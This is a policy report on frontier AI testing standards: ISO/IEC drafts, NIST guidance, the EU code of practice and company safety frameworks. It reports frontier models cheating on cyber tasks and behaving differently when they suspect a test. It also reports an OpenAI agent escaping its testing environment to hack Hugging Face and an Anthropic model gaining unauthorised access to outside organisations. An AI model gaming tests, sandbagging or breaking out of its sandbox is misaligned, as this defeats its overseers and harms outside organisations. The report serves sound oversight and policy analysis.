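The closest international project is Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, the series on testing AI. According to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a page from the German standards body DIN, the project began on 12 September 2025 in a joint working group of SC 42 and the ISO/IEC subcommittee for software engineering. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, which means it is registered and has a working draft but is well short of publication. It is planned as a technical specification, a format ISO uses for subjects that are still developing.

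The scope of *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, from BSI, the British standards body, covers requirements and guidance for assessing generative systems that take and return text. It includes red teaming, documentation and the interpretation of results, and treats safety as part of quality. This focus on text is better suited to assessing a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen than an agent that breaks into computers. The scope does not include a pass mark. Similarly, an earlier ISO/IEC specification on evaluating AI quality gives no exact metrics or thresholds because they vary from system to system, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of standards. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2026), TR 42106, surveys ways of varying benchmarks between systems. What appears to be an earlier draft, from BIS, the Indian standards body, aimed only to examine whether this was feasible.

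NIST's "zero draft" project is meant to give standards bodies a starting text. It produced an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) commented on it that September. NIST acknowledged in the outline that formal proofs of correctness are often not feasible for large models and that tests of them usually yield probabilities. The Forum pointed out that the outline did not define the difference between a model and a system. Filters and other safeguards can make a finished chat service behave differently from the model inside it, so a law that adopted the test would have to specify whether the model or the service had to pass. The Forum also wanted NIST to clarify whether the standard would cover conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets stated requirements.

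NIST's own guidance is further along but also unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026 that covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the network of institutes was still citing the initial draft in July. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test.

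NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), describes a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital checking its own software may well prefer a custom test. But two organisations that each built their own tests could not use them to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold they shared.

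The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is also the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "superintelligence", the government's new term, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Tests for particular dangers are appearing separately. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemical risk, through a partnership with NIST's AI centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

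### Joint work by government institutes

The network behind the July guide began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a pilot that November, American, British and Singaporean experts jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and exercises in 2025 extended the work to more languages and to AI agents. Joint tests can show where institutes get different results from the same model, but they are research into testing methods and do not set limits for developers to meet.

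The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, wrote its guide for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading. The guide does not cover red teaming, agents, human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. It therefore does not give evaluators an agreed method for the tests that matter most to frontier regulation.

### Saturation and cheating

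Frontier models can saturate a benchmark within months, meaning that strong models all score near the top and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. An ISO project can take three years, so a benchmark may be saturated before a standard that includes it is published. A saturated benchmark still shows that a model has passed a low threshold, but developers can no longer use it to show that a model is safe, and testers cannot use it to tell whether a model gives an attacker modest help or a great deal.

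Test questions that end up in a model's training data also spoil a benchmark. Hugging Face (2025), the platform for sharing AI models, asked NIST to address both problems in its testing standard. In July 2026 NIST launched an evaluation programme that uses data the models have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It starts with models that handle images as well as text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*), not with weapons or cyberattacks. A standard could similarly fix the method and let a trusted body replace the tasks. The new tasks would have to be as hard as the old ones, or the threshold would change without a decision by any legislature. Secret tasks would also be harder for a developer to challenge.

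Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. All five frontier models that AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). By December, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models reportedly cheated far less (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Standards can help reduce cheating, and the network's guide already recommends cutting off internet access when a task doesn't need it and searching the transcripts for shortcuts.

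### Models that suspect a test

Test awareness is harder to deal with. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases in a pre-release trial. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested and behave no differently. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Outside evidence is limited and mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line saying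 the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The work took a few days and used a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a wrong one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also hinted at the purpose, which may explain the line's large effect.

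A standard could require testers to compare results with real use, vary the cues in the prompt, report any sign that the model recognised the test, and use realistic settings, such as those AISI simulates with a purpose-built tool. These steps would not guarantee an accurate result, because a model can recognise a test without showing this in its output, and measuring such hidden awareness is still an open research problem. After testing two earlier Anthropic models for sabotage of safety research, AISI said it could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour. A standard could require testers to disclose this kind of doubt.

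### The Frontier Model Forum's case for threat modelling

The Forum told NIST that general testing rules are not enough for the most capable models. A test for software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, the Forum's example, is fairly easy to specify, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum therefore wanted an appendix to the standard with separate guidance based on the methods in its members' safety frameworks. Those methods rely heavily on threat modelling, or working out who might cause harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. The Forum also asked for specialists in fields such as virology to take part and, as it had in 2024, for attention to marginal risk.

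Threat modelling would help with the laboratory example because it gives a reason to choose between three attempts and five, and between a textbook and a search engine. It also gives developers more discretion. A company that imagines a clumsy attacker will choose an easier test than one that imagines a patient, well-funded group, and the Forum's members would be writing threat models for their own products. A standard could limit this discretion by specifying a few common scenarios, including the attacker's skill, budget, time and existing tools, and letting each developer add others. The Forum did not propose common scenarios, but it wanted the frontier guidance to extend existing ISO/IEC standards and to go to SC 42, where national bodies could dispute the companies' choices.

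## The EU code of practice for models with systemic risk

The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to support the EU's binding AI Act. The code covers much of what the Frontier Model Forum later wanted from a testing standard, including threat modelling and tests of dangerous capabilities. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, which took about nine months.

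### The Act's duties and the code's legal role

Providers (companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market) have four extra duties under the AI Act if their model carries systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its equipment against theft and attack. The Act states these duties in a few lines, but the code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, describes in detail one way to meet them. The code's other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

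Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to show that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that it does not. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. No harmonised standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The code is meant to serve until one does, and that standard would carry the stronger presumption of conformity.

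The code's introduction also recognises that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these address the same matters as the code. Relying on them would currently help a company more with organising its risk management than with deciding which capabilities are too dangerous.

### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the models.

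The risks this definition covers change as the most advanced models improve. Suppose a model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and two years later much stronger models are on sale. The older model is still as useful to an attacker, but the risk may fall outside the definition because the model's capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models. The advantage of this approach is that legislators do not have to keep rewriting the list of covered capabilities.

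The Act defines "risk" in terms of harm, much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, so South, the developer in the earlier biological example, could not subtract the value of vaccine research from its risk estimate. The code's measure on risk acceptance doesn't mention benefits, so it is less clear whether South could cite them when deciding how much risk to accept.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about

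6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the figure would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply. A provider can try to rebut it, and the Commission can designate a less heavily trained model if its capabilities are comparable.

The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting thought that this threshold would soon cover too many models. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, they said that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that by some estimates hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier to contest, or consider measures of capability instead.

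The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but seems to have left the definition and the threshold unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, and none concerns either one. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amending regulation does not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models.

### From the framework to a decision

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the code's term for a frontier safety framework. OpenAI uses one document to meet both this requirement and California's. The framework describes how the company will assess its models, which levels of risk will trigger which safeguards, and who is responsible. The company must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of giving the framework final approval.

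Before releasing a model, the company follows much the same steps as in ISO 31000. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. The code's vocabulary is clearer in one respect, since it uses "model evaluation" only for tests and calls the decision on whether the risks are acceptable an "acceptance determination".

ISO 31000 leaves the choice of risks to the organisation. Under the code, every signatory must assess four:

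- **CBRN weapons and materials:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

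The company must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power.

The entry on loss of control fills a gap in NIST's draft guidance on misuse. The CBRN entry is as imprecise as its American counterpart, because "significantly" is no easier to measure than "substantially" and the code gives no figure for either the novice's gain or the resulting risk.

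### Dangerous capabilities and propensities

The code lists 14 capabilities and ten propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. It defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". The capabilities include offensive hacking, automating AI research and "capabilities to evade human oversight". The propensities include colluding with other AI systems, resisting changes to the model's goals, and "lawlessness", which means acting "without reasonable regard to legal duties" that would bind a person in a similar position.

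Separating the two is useful because they call for different evidence. A tester can instruct a model to disable its monitoring software to show that it is able to, but has to observe the model on an ordinary task to find out whether it tends to. The code's definition of deception covers sandbagging by a model that has detected a test.

The entries are weak legal definitions because they do not state how capable or how badly inclined a model must be before it becomes dangerous. Some, such as using tools or processing several kinds of media, describe useful features of most frontier models. The lists work better as a guide to where a company should look for risks. "Lawlessness" comes closest to a test a court could apply, since courts already judge whether people have shown reasonable regard for others' rights.

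### Where the tiers lie

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define risk tiers, which are the code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, though they may also incorporate propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model can do. For other systemic risks, the signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

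| Step | What the code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Four risks that every signatory assesses | Which further risks are systemic, and which scenarios to study |
| Testing | Enough effort to match a relevant attacker; outside evaluators in most cases | Tasks, scoring and the baseline for comparison |
| Acceptance | Measurable tiers, a safety margin, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is, and what counts as acceptable |
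| Safeguards | Adequate resistance to attempts to get round them | Which combination of filters, refusals, staged access and other measures to use |
| Security | Protection against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million | Alternatives to the listed measures that achieve the same objectives |

Suppose North and South both sign the code. North sets its first biological tier at the point where a model doubles a novice's chance of success, and South sets its own at a tenfold increase. Their models are identical, and each triples that chance. North's model has passed North's first tier, so North must apply the safeguards it planned for that level and define a higher tier that the model has not reached. South's model has not passed any of South's tiers. Both sets of tiers refer to capabilities and are measurable, at least in principle.

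Under the code, South would still have to explain why a tenfold increase is an appropriate tier and why the risk below it is acceptable. It would also need a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model and for safeguards that fail. The AI Office could reject the explanation, so South would be under more pressure than under ISO/IEC 23894. But the code doesn't contain a number the AI Office could use to prove South wrong.

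CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies a more modest benefit. Providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance, which stops them from adjusting it to suit a model they want to release. This benefit is limited because a company can update its framework. But the company must record how and why in a changelog, and the AI Office would see a change that suited it shortly before a launch.

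Common tiers would solve the problem more directly. In June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the groundwork for a "gold standard" for such tiers. The experts favoured quantitative tiers because these show more clearly how a hazardous capability is linked to the expected harm, with systematic qualitative modelling where quantification fails. They concluded that a complete standard would need further work.

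A company can follow much of the code's structure without showing convincingly that its models' risks are acceptable. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a template framework that draws mainly on the code's Safety and Security chapter and contains sample language and gaps for companies to fill in. METR warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels" and that a company using it might not fully comply with the code.

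### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk that has tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also use forecasts it produces jointly with other companies.

A company might estimate a 20% chance of passing its next cyber tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year. If the necessary security work takes nine months, the company should start now. The AI Office could also compare forecasts with what happened to see which companies regularly underestimate their progress.

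However, the forecasts depend on each company's tiers. North would forecast when a model will reach its second tier, which lies above a twofold increase, while South would forecast when one will reach a tenfold increase. South could therefore report a later date even if both companies expected the same progress. The AI Office would need to convert the forecasts to a common measure before using them to judge how quickly the industry is approaching a danger.

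### Tests and safeguards

The code settles some of the questions that arose in the earlier laboratory test. Testers must work at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario would, so three attempts per problem would be too few if the attacker could make five. Testers also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time to test it. The code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. It does not specify whether the novices in the comparison should have a textbook or a search engine.

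Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company can proceed without them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to proceed. The second exception is practical because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the check on risks that few outsiders know how to test.

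Providers are exempt from the code's security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable one. This is a form of marginal risk assessment with downloadable models as the baseline, so the exemption covers more models as the best downloadable ones improve.

### Reports and responsibility

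A signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what could foreseeably undermine that judgement. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can examine more than the scores. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. The company publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

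The company must also divide responsibility for risk among its staff and directors. The code distinguishes overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company meets this requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. An executive with both roles might have to choose between delaying a product and reporting that it was safe.

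Even this fairly conventional part of the code has needed interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. Companies that need a checklist to assign a risk officer will probably need at least as much help deciding what makes a risk tier "appropriate".

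### Incident deadlines

The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

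The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that the model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These rules are among the code's most precise, and a regulator can check compliance with them much more easily than it can check a risk tier.

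### Who signed and who refused

By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, objecting that other parts of the code, especially the copyright chapter, were overreaching and harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the initial list.

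Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Act does not mention forecasts of risk tiers or a chief risk officer. But the Act's duties are so general that any useful guidance would have to add detail, and Meta remains free to propose different methods of complying.

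The Commission has given companies reasons to sign the code. It has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information about how they comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms, so a company doesn't have to deal with 27 national regulators on these duties.

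The Commission first used its new powers in late August. It required leading developers to provide information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies. By 9 October, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, had named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had to answer questions about cyberattacks by their systems.

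That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient. Its formal requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

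It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The opposing argument is that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code commits signatories to manage risks throughout development and to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope, so a signatory could breach these commitments without breaking the law.

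In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups and their supporters. In the letter, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to develop its own capacity to verify test results and computing use. The chairs of the chapter made a related point in 2025, when they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

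*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that, by early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

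## Company safety frameworks and the US standard now being drafted

The EU code lets each company set its own risk tiers, so the most specific published thresholds for a dangerous model are in the companies' frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the South Korean firm Naver. California has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

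### How a framework works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes common practice among the Forum's members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A framework starts with a short list of risk domains. A risk belongs on the list if the model adds to what existing tools can do, the harm could be severe and widespread as well as sudden or irreversible, and there is a credible path to that harm. Every member covers at least two of three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour, which includes AI that rapidly improves itself.

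The developer then sets two kinds of threshold for each domain. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology". The second kind is a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards, which determines whether the company can release the model or train it further. A model that crosses the first threshold needs more protection, but the company may still release it.

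Tests can suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold, but they are rarely conclusive. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company's routine tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier, but they cannot establish that it has. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts, and makes a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

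In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. It now sets out its arguments in long risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A regulator would have to judge such arguments, which takes more expertise than checking a score. An outsider couldn't run a fixed set of tests under either company's framework and be confident of reaching the same conclusion as the company.

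The safeguards a company applies depend on which threshold a model reaches. For models that can help novices with known biological weapons, Anthropic promises at least its "ASL-3" protections. These include filters on what the model receives and produces, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but gives no figure for that level.

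### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. The table paraphrases its thresholds and the nearest tiers in OpenAI's framework.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Tier 2: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
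| New biological or chemical weapons | A well-resourced team could use the model in place of a scarce, world-leading specialist to develop and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | Tier 3: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
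| Cyberattacks | No threshold in this policy | Tier 3: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal |
| Automated AI research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | No separate tier; the loss-of-control tiers include self-improvement |
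| Loss of control | People rely heavily on a model with access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Tier 3: the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

The two thresholds for known weapons look similar but differ in the scale of harm. Suppose a model helps a chemistry graduate make enough of a known poison to kill 20 people. OpenAI's Tier 2 would apply as worded, but Anthropic's threshold would not, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic damage" to mean something closer to a threat to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI might reply that its whole framework concerns severe harm, and that it gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident as an example. Even harm on that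 scale is far smaller than what Anthropic describes.

Suppose a second model can direct laboratory robots through the whole synthesis of a regulated virus with nobody in the room. The model would be in OpenAI's top tier. Under Anthropic's policy, it would reach the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, because the virus already exists.

The cyber row has a gap. A model that could break into hardened power stations unaided would be in OpenAI's top cyber tier but would not cross any cyber threshold in Anthropic's main policy. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law. Anthropic says this framework also sorts capabilities into tiers and covers CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. Comparing companies only by their best-known policies would therefore give the wrong impression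 of what Anthropic assesses.

The two companies' approaches to loss of control differ more fundamentally. Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model. A moderately capable model could cross it if a company let it write code for its successors and check the evidence about their safety, but the same model used for customer service chat would not. OpenAI's tiers depend on the model itself, however people use it. Tier 3 also appears to require both superhuman work and an ability to hide from monitoring, so a superhuman automated researcher that monitors could reliably watch would not reach it.

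Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has the same basic structure, with thresholds called critical capability levels. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains and merged its domains for misalignment and AI research. The framework aims to address "high-impact capabilities", which is also a legal term in the EU AI Act. In 2025 the Forum reported a provision under which Google might lower the security level for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones, provided those had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. A rival with a fixed baseline would have to keep the same model at its original security level.

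### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most mathematical of these definitions, and it shows how hard they are to write. Anthropic measures progress as growth in "effective" scale, which combines more computing power with better algorithms. In its example, each improves threefold in a year, so the combined growth is ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

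The July revision addressed the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI systems doing research, but stays at ninefold with them. They have doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold growth also produce ninefold growth. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the overall pace has not increased and might not do so in future. This is reasonable if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it means a company could depend on AI for much of its research and remain below the threshold, unless its models could also replace all its human researchers.

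On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one concerns the company's research and the other a single model.

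A law that borrowed this definition would have to specify which of the two it meant. Testers could examine Mythos 5.2 for months without learning whether Anthropic as a whole had crossed the threshold. They would learn more from confidential data on the company's progress, but they would still have to decide whether to accept Anthropic's forecast.

### Anthropic's retreat from unilateral commitments

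Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. According to the Forum's 2025 report, however, Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures. It would still have to be more careful than the rival.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do as a company from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

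In the row for new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models that could help create them roughly to "SL4", a demanding security level defined by the research organisation RAND. But Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it already uses for known weapons, to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting these threats.

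Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies when one competitor at that level is careless and close behind, which is probably the most dangerous of the three situations.

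*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic chose to postpone a release to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was not satisfactory. This is evidence that competition does not always prevent a pause. But Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so a regulator could not have used one to order the delay.

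### The dispute over baselines

The Forum found that its members disagreed about whether to compare a model with what was available at a fixed date (a static baseline) or with what is available now, including rival models (a marginal baseline). In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards. Microsoft compared models with current tools, including downloadable models, and Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similar system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it had to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor.

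The Forum calls the main weakness of marginal baselines "risk creep". Suppose six companies release models in turn, and each model raises the chance of an attack by 20% over what was already possible. Every company considers 20% acceptable. After the sixth release, the chance is

1.2^6 ≈ 3

times its original level. With a fixed baseline and a limit of 50%, the third company would have had to stop, because 1.2^3 is about 1.7.

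A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If the first two companies ignored the limit and tripled the risk between them, the third would do little for public safety by withholding a model that added no further risk. The Forum also notes that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

It left the question open and suggested harmonised practices. One option was for developers to keep their safeguards at least as strict as those common in the industry and share enough information for others to do the same. This would discourage a race to the bottom but would not raise a standard that was already too low.

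Companies can also combine the two baselines. OpenAI's biological Tier 2 compares a model with the tools of 2021, so the model's assessed risk does not fall when a rival releases something similar. Anthropic now allows itself to justify a release partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

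### INCITS project 594202x

The most direct attempt to turn these practices into a formal standard publicly began on 16 June 2026, when ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join an INCITS project called *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The project's number is INCITS 594202x, where "202x" presumably stands for a publication year still to be decided.

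INCITS is running the project, and Rohit Israni, chief executive of CertientAI, chairs its AI committee. The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and the distinct risks they may create for public safety and security, such as advanced cyber and biological threats. It is meant to cover all of risk management, from identifying risks to dealing with them.

The Frontier Model Forum has a prominent part in the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed it in the announcement, and ANSI chose him to moderate a session on it at a July conference, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The project fits the Forum's earlier request to NIST for separate guidance on frontier models. However, the Forum had wanted that guidance to go to the international committee, SC 42, and an American standard would not automatically become an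 international one.

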